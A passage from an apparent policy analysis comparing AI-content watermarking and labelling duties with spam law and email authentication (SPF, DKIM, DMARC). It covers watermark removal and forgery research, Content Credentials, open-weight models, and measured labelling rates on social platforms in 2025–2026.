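These losses would affect later attempts to measure compliance. Suppose that 95 percent of AI text comes from providers that mark everything, and that people typically change a quarter of the words before publishing. If OpenAI's results apply, a survey of published text would find the mark in about 16 percent of AI passages (95 percent × 17 percent). That is similar to the figures for spam, even though nearly every provider would have obeyed the law.

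### What the impossibility proof assumes

Lee and Cho describe a 2024 proof that having a generative model redraw a picture removes any watermark that changes the pixels by no more than a limited amount.

The argument depends on the mark being small. Suppose the marked picture lies a distance Δ from the unmarked original, and redrawing shifts each of them at random by a typical amount *σ* in every direction. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the best possible detector could recognize 99.6 percent of marked pictures if Δ is five times *σ*, but only 3.4 percent if Δ is half of *σ*. Better engineering cannot improve on that detector, because the redrawn picture no longer contains the information needed to do so.

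However, the more redrawing scrambles the picture, the more of the original detail it changes. This may make the result useless to an advertiser who needs an exact product photograph, but a propagandist with a blurry fake of a politician may not mind.

The proof applies most naturally to marks like SynthID, which are added to a finished picture and have to stay invisible. SynthID's designers limit the difference that people can perceive, which is not quite the same as limiting the change in the pixels. The proof doesn't cover methods that hide the mark in the starting noise, because they produce a different picture rather than a slightly altered copy of an unmarked one, and the distance between the two can be large. Somebody may still find another way to remove such a mark.

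Gowal and colleagues wrote that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they could. A regulator needs to know how many people will go to that trouble and expense, and a law that requires marks to be "robust" only "as far as is technically feasible" allows for that number to change.

### False marks on genuine material

A mark can also appear on content that the AI system didn't make. Legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty person gains when the public knows recordings can be fake. As Villegas Bravo explained, someone caught on a real recording can claim that AI made it. A forged watermark would make that claim look like a technical finding. It could also make an AI company appear responsible for a defamatory text that its model didn't write.

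CAN-SPAM did not have the problem of false labels on genuine material, because people had little reason to write "This is an advertisement" on a stranger's private message, and nobody would have treated the words as proof that it was one.

Milis and colleagues measured how often people could forge text watermarks onto human-written answers. Forgery succeeded in at most 0.4 percent of attempts without access to a detector, and in at most about 1 percent with a detector that answered only yes or no. With a detector that revealed a score for every token, it succeeded in 1 to 79 percent of attempts, depending on the watermark and the kind of attack. Access to a detector made less difference to removal because simple rewording already worked so often, so keeping detectors secret does more to protect people from false accusations than to prevent removal.

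The same researchers proposed a compromise in which the provider embeds the mark with two keys and publishes only one. Anyone can run the public test, and the provider keeps a fuller one. A genuine marked text should score about equally well on both keys. A forger who works with the public detector raises the public score but not the private one, and this imbalance reveals the forgery. In the experiments, the strongest forgeries almost always passed the public test, but the private test detected most of them. This approach could let platforms read each other's text marks without every provider sharing its private key, although the provider would still make the final determination.

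Even a genuine mark can mislead. Google's website reports whether AI created *or edited* a file, so a positive result for a news photograph does not prove that somebody invented the scene.

### Models that people can run themselves

Open-weight models are the hardest case for automatic marking. Their developers publish the parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Claude's and Mistral's text marks both work when software picks the next token, and SynthID marks a picture after the generator has finished it. In each case the marking code is separate from the model, so a person who runs the model on their own computer can leave that code out.

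The user, like the spammer, can then choose whether the mark appears. Several widely used open-weight models may never have had a text mark. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) reviewed vendors' documents in September 2026 and found no public claim of one for DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 or Qwen2 on the services it used. This doesn't prove that the marks were absent, but outsiders can't use an undocumented mark to check a text.

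One reply is to train the mark into the model. Stable Signature does this for images by retraining the last stage of the generator, so the user has no separate marking program to switch off. This stops casual users from removing the mark, but someone who has the model's parameters can retrain them or replace the stage that carries the mark. The reply is weaker for text, because the marks large providers use depend on how the software selects each word, not on what the model has learned.

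Another reply is to put duties on the sites that distribute models. From January 2027, California will ban these sites from knowingly hosting systems that don't mark their output. A host is easier to identify and hold to the law than the people who download from it. But the ban doesn't remove copies that people already have, which they can share through sites in other countries. The word "knowingly" also limits the host's duty if a developer claims that a model marks its output and nobody checks.

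Supporters of marking also point out that most people would rather open a website than install a model and find a computer powerful enough to run it. In the earlier condition, *L* < *p* × *F* + *c*, the effort of avoiding the mark (*c*) is therefore high for someone who wants one picture. The illustrator who stood to lose a $200 commission might accept a watermark that clients rarely check rather than spend a weekend setting up an alternative.

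This reply holds only while the convenient services mark their output. One person can install an open-weight model, leave out the marking code and sell access to others through an ordinary-looking website. For that site's customers, *c* falls to almost nothing. The operator would be a provider under EU law and would have to mark the output, but a small operator with a false address may be as hard to find as a spammer.

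### When AI content would start to look like spam

As with email, a few heavy producers could account for most AI content. The earlier formula, *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*k*), gives the share of AI content that is marked if *s* is the share of AI users whose tools mark their output and *k* is how many times as much each other user produces. If *s* is 99 percent and the remaining 1 percent of users each produce 100 times as much, only about half of all AI content is marked. If they each produce 10,000 times as much, only about 1 percent is marked.

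A business that floods the web with automatically written pages could have a *k* of that size, and it would save money by running its own model. A single harasser, or a fraudster who makes a few cloned voices, would barely affect the total. Mass-produced junk could therefore make the overall labelling rate for AI content collapse, or the rate could stay high while the most harmful fakes go unmarked. Only the first outcome would produce figures like those for spam, but the FTC's objection to "ADV" would apply again to the second.

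The outcome would differ from spam if most deceivers used the large services and didn't bother to remove the watermarks. Image watermarks that survive cropping and compression would then expose many fakes, provided that platforms checked for them. For text, asking a second model to reword a message usually removes the watermark, and a fraudster may do this just to improve the style.

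## The view that genuine material should be authenticated instead

Some critics of labelling would instead give photographers, publishers and businesses a way to sign the genuine material they send, with a signature that everyone else can check. They reason that honest producers have a reason to prove where their work came from, while deceivers have a reason to hide it.

In 2005 the FTC preferred authenticating email to requiring an "ADV" label, and mailbox providers have spent the two decades since building authentication. It now covers far more mail than the advertising notice ever seems to have covered. But most of the early reduction in spam came from other measures, and businesses adopted authentication slowly until large providers began refusing mail without it.

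### How a mail server checks the sender

The basic email system lets a sender type any "From" address, much as anyone can write a false return address on an envelope. Suppose a swindler sends a message that appears to come from bank.example. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, describe three checks that can expose the forgery:

1. **SPF (Sender Policy Framework).** The bank publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, in the public directory that computers use to look up domain names. The receiving server compares that list with the network address of the machine delivering the message.
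2. **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail).** The bank's server signs each message with a secret key. The receiving server finds the matching public key in the directory and uses it to check the signature, which fails if anyone has altered the body or the signed headers.
3. **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance).** The receiving server checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The bank also publishes its preference for messages that fail, which can be to do nothing, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

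DMARC is necessary because SPF checks a return address that servers exchange and recipients rarely see. A scammer who owns crook.example can pass SPF and DKIM for that domain while showing bank.example in the "From" line, and DMARC detects the mismatch.

None of the three checks evaluates the message's content. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current technical standard, explains that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised its use. A scammer can register bank-secure.example and pass every check, or use an unrelated domain and set the display name to "Your Bank". The receiving server can also ignore the bank's stated preference. DMARC was widely used long before it joined the internet's formal standards track on 20 May 2026 (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026).

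Spammers were among the first to authenticate their mail. Techdirt's *Spammers Continue To Be The Biggest (By Far) Supporters Of Email Authentication* reported a study from the mid-2000s in which 84 percent of the emails using SPF were spam, so an SPF record was clearly no sign of an honest sender. That figure is less damning than it sounds, because most email was spam anyway. MX Logic put the share at 67 percent in the first eight months of 2005.

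Later evidence from company mailboxes is similar. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) found that 10.4 percent of phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, passed DMARC in January 2020, compared with fewer than half of clean emails. At those rates, an office that received 1,000 clean emails and ten phishing emails, and refused everything that didn't pass, would have stopped about nine phishing emails and more than 500 clean ones. A provider could not sensibly refuse unauthenticated mail while so many honest senders had not set up the checks.

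### What first reduced the spam people saw

In its December 2005 report to Congress, the FTC attributed the fall in spam reaching inboxes to better anti-spam technology. Some of it worked at the sending end. Hijacked home computers had been delivering spam directly through port 25, the channel mail servers use to reach each other. Internet providers blocked that channel for ordinary customers and limited how many messages each could send. One provider told the FTC that after it did both, the share of spam leaving its network through hijacked computers fell almost to zero.

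Some email providers refused more than 80 percent of incoming traffic by blocking network addresses known for spam, before filtering the rest. FTC staff posted new email addresses online in the summer of 2005 to attract spam and found that the filters of two free email services stopped 86 and 95 percent of it. AOL said its members received 75 percent less spam in 2004 than in 2003.

None of these measures required spammers to identify themselves, but they blocked some legitimate mail and cost money. The email-marketing firm Lyris estimated that American providers wrongly filtered 3.3 percent of legitimate messages in the first quarter of 2005 and 1.4 percent in the second. Businesses' spending on anti-spam products reportedly rose from $300 million in 2003 to nearly $1 billion in 2004.

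CAN-SPAM contributed less directly. AOL kept a "whitelist" of bulk senders whose mail it would not block at the point of connection. According to the FTC, a sender could join only if its mail complied with CAN-SPAM and went to people who had given permission. AOL could therefore enforce the rules Congress had written by refusing mail, without identifying a spammer, serving legal papers or going to court.

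Authentication makes this kind of judgement more precise because a provider can build up a reputation for each domain from mail that the domain's owner authorised. Otherwise, complaints about a forged message may count against the bank whose name the swindler used. A spammer can still authenticate a new domain, but has to abandon it once enough recipients complain.

### When mailbox providers began refusing mail

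DMARC adoption was slow while it was voluntary. *The Evolution of DNS-based Email Authentication* put it at only about 11 percent in 2021, even after a tenfold rise in five years. American and British government domains were exceptions because their governments had ordered them to use DMARC. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that adoption among US federal agencies covered by a 2017 directive rose from about 14 percent to over 91 percent within eighteen months. A mandate can therefore work very well, at least when a government imposes it on a known list of its own agencies.

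Google had a different kind of power over private senders, because they needed to reach its users. In 2022 it began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail addresses. In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Kumaran (2023) reported that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75 percent. He also announced stricter rules, which Yahoo supported, for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. From February 2024 these bulk senders had to authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe from commercial messages with one click, and keep spam complaints below a set rate.

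Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says bulk senders must use both SPF and DKIM, and the domain in the "From" line must match at least one of them. They should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1 percent and never let it reach 0.3 percent, or 30 complaints per 10,000 messages. Google asks senders to process an unsubscribe request within 48 hours, whereas CAN-SPAM allows ten business days. CAN-SPAM also sets no limit on complaints, so a sender can obey the law and still exceed Gmail's limit.

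Google enforced the rules gradually and stepped up enforcement in November 2025. It may now delay or reject mail that fails authentication, or send it to the spam folder. A sender who omits one-click unsubscribe only loses access to Google's help with delivery problems. Microsoft introduced its own authentication rule on 5 May 2025 for domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day to Outlook.com accounts. According to Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, mail that fails goes to the junk folder and may later be rejected.

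Google has reported large effects, with 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024 and a 65 percent reduction overall, according to *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells email authentication. Kumaran wrote in 2023 that Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, so the reduction for all of 2024 equals about 18 days of blocking. Some of those unauthenticated messages were presumably legitimate.

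The effect on fraud is harder to isolate. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reported that Gmail users saw 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But Google had also introduced new AI filters that year, one of which blocked 20 percent more spam than before. Wen credited new security features in general and did not estimate how much the sender rules contributed.

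Independent measurements show slower progress across the internet. Länge and colleagues checked 100,000 of the most popular domains daily and found that the share with a DMARC record rose from 55.6 percent in April 2025 to 58.4 percent in December, while the share with the strictest settings and reporting switched on rose from 13.1 to 14.8 percent. In April, about half of the valid records requested no action against forged mail from either the main domain or its subdomains. The large providers' rules require a DMARC record but accept one that requests no action.

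Adoption may have levelled off since then. Chenard reported in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* that 58.1 percent of popular domains had a DMARC policy on 14 August 2026, and that 64 percent of those with a policy requested quarantine or rejection. Chenard heads a company that works on email authentication, and the two studies used different lists of domains. Still, a plateau would not be surprising, because the rules apply only to bulk senders and many popular websites send little mail.

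As with CAN-SPAM, counting messages gives different results from counting senders. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) cites data from the internet company Cloudflare showing that 89 percent of messages passed DMARC in the third quarter of 2026. Yet Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* reports that 46 percent of 450 million emails failed. Both figures come from Cloudflare, so the company probably counted different kinds of mail. Either way, a much larger share of email is authenticated than in 2020, and a provider can refuse the rest with less risk of losing genuine messages.

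### How Content Credentials work

The closest equivalent for media is *Content Credentials*, the public name for signed provenance records that follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021. OpenAI uses the standard to mark its synthetic images, and cameras can use it to record that they captured a scene.

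The record attached to a file, called a *manifest*, contains statements such as the camera model, the time and any edits. The software lists these statements in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key, much as a mail server signs a message under DKIM. If somebody later changes the recorded time, the signature no longer matches.

The manifest also has to be tied to one picture, or a forger could copy a genuine manifest into a fake. The software therefore calculates a *hash*, a short string of digits derived from the file's data, and includes it in the signed record. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash. Because the manifest usually sits inside the file, the calculation skips the bytes that hold it. To check the picture, a program repeats the calculation and compares the result with the signed hash.

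A valid signature proves little if nobody knows whose key made it. Each signer therefore has a *certificate*, a document in which a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular company or product. The checking program looks for that authority on a *trust list*. In 2025 C2PA opened a programme that assesses products before their makers can obtain certificates from authorities on its official list. Anyone can create a certificate and sign a file with it, but if the issuer isn't on the list, a checking program should report that it doesn't recognise the signer.

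When a photographer crops or otherwise edits a signed picture in a program that supports the standard, the program creates a new manifest that describes the change and refers to the camera's original manifest. A viewer can then trace the picture's history from the published version back to the camera.

### One photograph, from the camera to the news site

Suppose a photographer covers a flood for a regional newspaper. Her camera calculates a hash of each picture, records the time and signs the picture with a key stored in the device. Leica began selling the first camera with this feature, the M11-P, in 2023. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, adds Content Credentials to photographs taken with its own camera app.

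She crops and brightens the picture in a supported editing program, which adds both changes to the history and keeps the chain intact. If she uses an older program, it may delete the manifest when it saves the file, or it may keep the manifest but change the pixels. In the second case the hash no longer matches, and a checking program reports the same error for her honest crop as it would for a forger's alteration.

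The newspaper's website makes smaller copies of the picture for phones and computers. Publishing software often discards metadata from these copies to save space. To preserve the chain, the newspaper needs software that creates a new manifest for each copy and signs it with the newspaper's certificate. A reader who checks the picture can then see that the newspaper published it and that a camera captured the original.

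Finally, a reader posts a screenshot of the picture on a social network, and the screenshot doesn't contain the manifest. The newspaper could have added an invisible watermark that points to a copy of the manifest in an online database, or stored a *fingerprint*, a compact description of how the picture looks. Software could use either one to find the original record. But a fingerprint can also match a slightly altered copy, so somebody still has to compare the two pictures.

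Small losses at each step compound. If each of four steps preserves the credentials 90 percent of the time, 66 percent of pictures (0.9⁴) reach the reader with them intact. If each step preserves them 70 percent of the time, only 24 percent do.

When software strips out a camera's signature, the photographer loses her proof, so she and her newspaper have a reason to repair the chain. A deceiver gains nothing directly from that loss, whereas he benefits when software strips out a watermark that identifies a picture as synthetic.

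### What a signature cannot prove

A camera can produce a valid signature for a staged scene or a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image. Some Sony cameras can record depth information that helps reveal when the subject was a flat screen, but no camera can detect whether people are acting. Signing also doesn't stop someone from posting a signed picture of an old flood with a caption claiming that it happened yesterday. The signed date would contradict the caption, but only readers who checked the date would notice. A DMARC pass has the same limitation, since it confirms the sender's domain but not that the message is trustworthy.

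Stolen keys and faulty devices are a more technical problem. In September 2025 a photographer showed that the Nikon Z6III's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on an image the camera had not authentically captured. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates. Revocation lets checking programs reject signatures from a compromised source. But it also removes the authentication from genuine photographs signed with the same certificates, and it comes too late for people who have already relied on a false signature.

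A detailed record can endanger someone who photographs police violence, because the time, location and device details that make a picture convincing could also help the authorities find the person who took it. The C2PA standard does not require a photographer's name, and it lets an editor remove sensitive statements while leaving a record that something was removed. Even without a name, a certificate used for many pictures could link them to one device. Google's Pixel 10 avoids this by using a new key and certificate for each picture. These protections depend on the manufacturer's choices, and a government could still require cameras sold in its country to identify their owners.

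Small publishers face costs that a national broadcaster can absorb more easily. They may need new publishing software, a recognised certificate and someone to secure the signing key. Free software for creating manifests reduces the expense, and a website host could sign pictures for all its customers. Evidence from email suggests that such help increases adoption but does not make it universal. Chenard found DMARC policies on 89.4 percent of domains that appeared to receive mail through Microsoft 365 and 80.6 percent of those using Google Workspace, after adjusting for the sites' popularity. These are correlations, and better-organised companies may be more likely both to publish a policy and to buy those services.

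Signing could also cast suspicion on genuine pictures that lack a signature. This is the implied-truth problem in reverse. Suppose a feed contains 600 genuine photographs and 400 AI images, and only genuine photographs can carry a camera's signature. Let *a* be the share of images that are AI-generated and *q* the share of genuine photographs that are signed. The chance that an unsigned image is AI-generated is

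*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)).

If 5 percent of the genuine photographs are signed, this chance is 41 percent, barely above the original 40. At 50 percent it is 57 percent, and at 90 percent it is 87 percent. While few people sign, a missing signature gives viewers almost no information. Once most people sign, viewers have good reason to doubt the 60 genuine photographs that remain unsigned, which may come from people with old phones or from witnesses who switched the feature off for their own safety.

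Supporters can reply that viewers should treat an unsigned picture as unverified rather than false, and look for other evidence, such as a second witness. That is sound advice for a journalist who has time to investigate a photograph, but somebody scrolling through hundreds of posts is unlikely to follow it. The harm therefore depends heavily on how apps present unsigned pictures.

### The missing gatekeeper

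A business that ignored Google's email authentication rules in 2024 risked losing contact with customers who used Gmail. If those customers brought in $2,000 a month and setting up authentication cost $500, the business had good reason to pay. A photographer who buys a signing camera and keeps the credentials intact usually gets no comparable return, because no major social network refuses or demotes photographs just for being unsigned. Networks also may not preserve or display the credentials.

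A social network could not safely copy Gmail's policy today. Kumaran wrote that many bulk senders already met most of the new requirements before Google enforced them. But most genuine photographs come from devices or apps that don't sign them, so a ban on unsigned pictures would remove far more genuine pictures than fakes. It would also keep out many of the witnesses whose pictures matter most in a war or an uprising.

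Gmail's threshold of 5,000 messages a day would also be hard to apply to media. It worked because bulk mailers send a lot of email and can afford to hire someone to set up the checks. A similar rule for high-volume publishers would cover news agencies and advertisers but miss an account that has never posted before, even though a single fake video from it can reach millions of people.

The most practical gatekeepers may therefore be organisations that already choose what to accept. A picture agency could require credentials from its regular photographers, and a social network could require them for photographs in political advertisements. Either could warn people about missing credentials at first and refuse files without them later, as Google did with bulk email. An agency would still need another way to check pictures from passers-by, who are often the only people present when news breaks.

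When California's coming duties for platforms and camera makers take effect, a photographer who leaves the camera's provenance option off will still be able to post the picture. The law does not require platforms to show it to fewer people.

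## Whether AI developers and platforms apply the labels

Nearly all the large AI companies that researchers have tested mark the images and videos their tools produce, so this first step of labelling works far better for AI than it did for spam. Social networks then lose much of that advantage. They strip most metadata from uploads, and they labelled 61 percent of AI files in the latest test. In ordinary feeds, about a third of realistic fakes on sensitive subjects carried a label.

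A label can go missing at four points. The AI tool may not add a mark, the platform may delete the mark, the platform may not display a visible label based on it, and the user may not disclose that the post is AI-generated. The rates for these steps can't be multiplied, because some studies count tools, some count files and some count posts.

### Which AI tools mark their output

The study that covered the most tools was done before the legal duty began. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 image generators. Ten belonged to companies that had trained their own models, and ten ran on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The other 30 were top results in Apple's App Store and Google Search, and many of them ran on another company's model.

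The researchers asked each tool for a picture of "A PhD student" and for an obvious deepfake, usually Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata and watermarks and read the companies' documentation and any public code.

A study of 50 AI image tools found a machine-readable mark in 19 of them, or 38 percent, though five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures. Eight of the ten tools from companies with their own models used a mark, compared with 11 of the other 40. Small developers often lost the watermark that came with another company's model. For example, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs build a watermark into some of their models, but the researchers couldn't detect it in many of the apps that used those models. The true share may be slightly higher than 38 percent, because the researchers could test only for watermarks with a public detection tool.

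Visible labels were much rarer. Four tools put one on every picture, and five more let users avoid it, in some cases by paying for a subscription. In those cases, the label served more to promote the paid plan than to warn viewers.

In September 2026, after the EU duty had begun, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). Fifteen of the files carried a machine-readable mark. The other two came from Luma, which added only a visible watermark.

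The September 2026 sample contained mostly well-known companies, so its result of nine out of ten is more comparable to the group in which eight out of ten already used marks in 2025 than to the overall figure of 38 percent. Five companies appear in both studies (Adobe, Google, OpenAI, Runway and xAI), and all five marked their images both times, but some of their marks have become harder to remove. By September 2026, pictures from OpenAI and Runway carried Google's SynthID watermark as well as signed Content Credentials, and xAI had moved from ordinary metadata to Content Credentials. The September test didn't include the kind of small apps that mostly lacked marks in 2025, so it doesn't show whether the law has affected them.

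Files from two of the ten tools, Kling and HappyHorse, carried a metadata field called "AIGC", which China's national standard prescribes. The Chinese rule therefore affects some files that people use abroad. Two tools are too few to estimate how many companies in China comply.

The law's effect is easier to see for text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that Google had been watermarking text since 2024, while OpenAI had built a text watermark but withheld it. In August 2026, Anthropic began marking text from all its models worldwide, including older ones, according to MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026). OpenAI followed in October for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but only in the EU, according to Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026).

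### What happens to a mark on upload

In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* tested whether Content Credentials survive on social media. Journalists made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the video's credentials named OpenAI and stated that AI had created it. They then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings.

All eight platforms removed the credentials. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, and it read "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI, and appeared only when people opened the video's description. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the largest social networks, sit on the steering committee of the coalition that maintains the standard. One clip isn't enough to estimate how often platforms label AI-generated media, but it shows that even companies that helped develop the standard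 were deleting the data.

In the September 2026 test, a year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals, including most metadata, were still missing, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could read. Those tools look for watermarks as well as metadata.

A platform can read the metadata and label the post before deleting the data, so its own viewers may still see a label. But if someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere, the second platform receives a file without the metadata. Of the four platforms, only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files. YouTube did so for some files.

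The Post also reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. OpenAI seems to have added the credentials since then, because a video that the researchers made through its developer site in September 2026 carried them. The platforms still deleted the data.

### How often platforms label AI files

Researchers can measure a platform's labelling rate by sampling posts from its feed or by uploading files they know are AI-generated. Uploading gives a more reliable rate because the number of AI-generated files is certain. When researchers sample a feed, they have to judge which posts are AI-generated, and they are most likely to miss the most convincing ones.

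Suppose a feed contains 1,000 AI posts and 400 of them carry a label, a true rate of 40 percent. If researchers recognise only 600 of the AI posts and 300 of those carry a label, they will report 50 percent. If 180 of the 600 carry a label, they will report 30 percent. They can't tell whether their figure is too high or too low, because they don't know what share of the posts they missed carry a label.

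Upload tests, however, measure only how well a platform detects and labels an intact file, because the researchers don't tamper with the files or declare that AI made them. They can't show what happens when someone who wants to deceive people removes the mark before uploading.

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran the first large test of whether platforms label AI-generated media in autumn 2025. Over three weeks it posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169, or 33 percent. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55 percent, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label output from their own AI systems.

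Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved, according to its report *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Whether a file was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the platform and the device used to upload it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every file from OpenAI, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026). Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to files from its own AI website.

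In a case about a misleading AI post, the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, expressed concern about reports that only some of the output from Meta's own AI tools received proper labels.

In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues posted their 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos among them to YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent. That total isn't directly comparable with Indicator's results, because the researchers used ten tools and Indicator used three. The table below also gives the September results for Google, Meta and OpenAI files alone.

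| Platform | March 2026: Google, Meta and OpenAI files | September 2026: same three companies | September 2026: all ten tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 5 of 5 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | About a third | 3 of 5 | 10 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 4 of 5 | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 1 of 2 | 5 of 8 |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested | Not tested |

Instagram's labelling almost certainly improved, because five labels in a row would have been very unlikely if it were still labelling one file in seven. The choice of upload device could explain part of the change. The samples for TikTok and YouTube are too small to show a trend.

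The type of mark made a large difference to the September results:

| What the file carried | Uploads | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Content Credentials (Adobe, CapCut, Gemini, Grok, OpenAI, Runway) | 38 | 28 (74%) |
| Other metadata (HappyHorse, Kling, Meta AI) | 14 | 6 (43%) |
| Visible watermark only (Luma) | 7 | 2 (29%) |

Marking a file in a format that platforms recognise seems to help, but it isn't enough. TikTok has a published policy of looking for Content Credentials, yet it missed both OpenAI files, which had them. X missed all seven files from Adobe, CapCut, HappyHorse and Kling. US platforms may not recognise the "AIGC" field that Chinese law requires, even if it satisfies Chinese regulators.

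None of these failures necessarily breaks European law, since Article 50 puts no labelling duty on platforms. A different law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, public security and similar interests. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do this but doesn't require them.

### What people see in their feeds

Upload tests show what platforms do with intact files, but viewers also see files that other people have edited, downloaded and reposted. To study these, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. They searched for 15 terms related to public risks, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake". Three experts then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 400 of them from the risk-related searches.

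The experts identified 43 deepfakes among those 400, and 14 of them (33 percent) carried a platform's AI label. With so few deepfakes, the true rate for searches like these could plausibly be from about 20 to 48 percent. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views, so they were prominent enough that the platforms had reason to check them.

Labels were considerably more common on AI posts that the researchers found with the AI-related search terms. This is what the FTC would have expected, since somebody who writes "madewithai" under a video isn't trying to fool anyone. The platforms' software may also use such words as a clue, or these users may be less likely to remove the marks from their files.

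Even experts found it hard to tell whether software had generated or altered a post. Two who examined the same post agreed 83 percent of the time. Five posts in which they saw no clear signs of AI carried a platform's label, so their count probably missed some of the most convincing fakes.

Earlier feed studies provide a rough comparison. In 2025 the research group AI Forensics searched TikTok for popular hashtags unrelated to AI. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that 42 percent of the AI posts were labeled in the first round of collection and 59 percent in the second. On Instagram, AI Forensics found only 13 AI posts, three of which (23 percent) were labeled.

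The 33 percent from 2026 doesn't mean that labelling got worse. AI Forensics counted all AI imagery, including obvious fantasy, and treated hashtags that disclosed the use of AI as labels. The 2026 figure covers only platform labels on realistic fakes from risk-related searches. Of all the AI-generated or computer-rendered posts in the 2026 sample, 58 percent had either a platform label or a visible notice in the picture.

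Labels can also be hard to find. Viewers could see 60 percent of Instagram's AI labels and 82 percent of YouTube's without opening the description. The study also counted the rest as labels, but someone scrolling past would have missed them.

### How many users declare their AI content

Declarations by users are the closest equivalent to the CAN-SPAM notice. They are the hardest to measure because a label often doesn't show who applied it.

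AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* identified 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI content, including fake medical advice and sexualised images. Together they had published more than 43,000 posts. The owners left about half of their AI content unlabelled, and TikTok itself labelled less than 1.38 percent, so nearly all the labelling at that time depended on the owners.

Like spammers, accounts of this kind were a small share of users but produced most of the material, over 80 percent of the AI imagery in TikTok's search results. Spammers hardly ever used "ADV", but these accounts labelled about half of their posts as AI-generated. Many of them apparently saw little risk in admitting that AI had made their videos. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok, which may explain why.

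Ordinary businesses are no better at labelling AI content. *Should Marketers Label AI-Generated Content on Social Media?*, an undated survey of over 1,600 marketers by the software-review site Capterra, found that fewer than a third consistently labelled the AI content they posted to social platforms. The average company was using AI for 39 percent of its social media content. The marketers reported on their own behaviour, and people tend to exaggerate how well they follow rules, so the true share who label consistently may be lower.

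By August 2026, the platforms had applied most of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok. Users had applied 42 percent of the labels on Instagram and 37 percent of those on TikTok. These are shares of the labels, not of all AI posts, so they don't measure how many users left their AI posts unlabeled.

The platforms' rules give users limited reason to declare AI content. X has no general requirement to label it, and Instagram's requirement covers realistic video and audio but not still images. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, found that only a few platforms do more than add the missing label when a user breaks the disclosure rules. A user who expects only an added label loses nothing by waiting to see whether the platform notices.

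### What regulators can check

So far, the easiest breach to prove involves the detection tools that must accompany the marks. California requires large providers to offer these tools, and 82 companies promised them by signing the relevant part of the EU's code of practice. In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported on a test, run with WITNESS, of 13 companies large enough to fall under the Californian law. Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all of the company's own test images.

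An investigator can check whether a tool exists by visiting the company's website. At California's rate of $5,000 per violation per day, a company without one for 100 days could owe $500,000. That would hurt a start-up but hardly affect Meta or Google.

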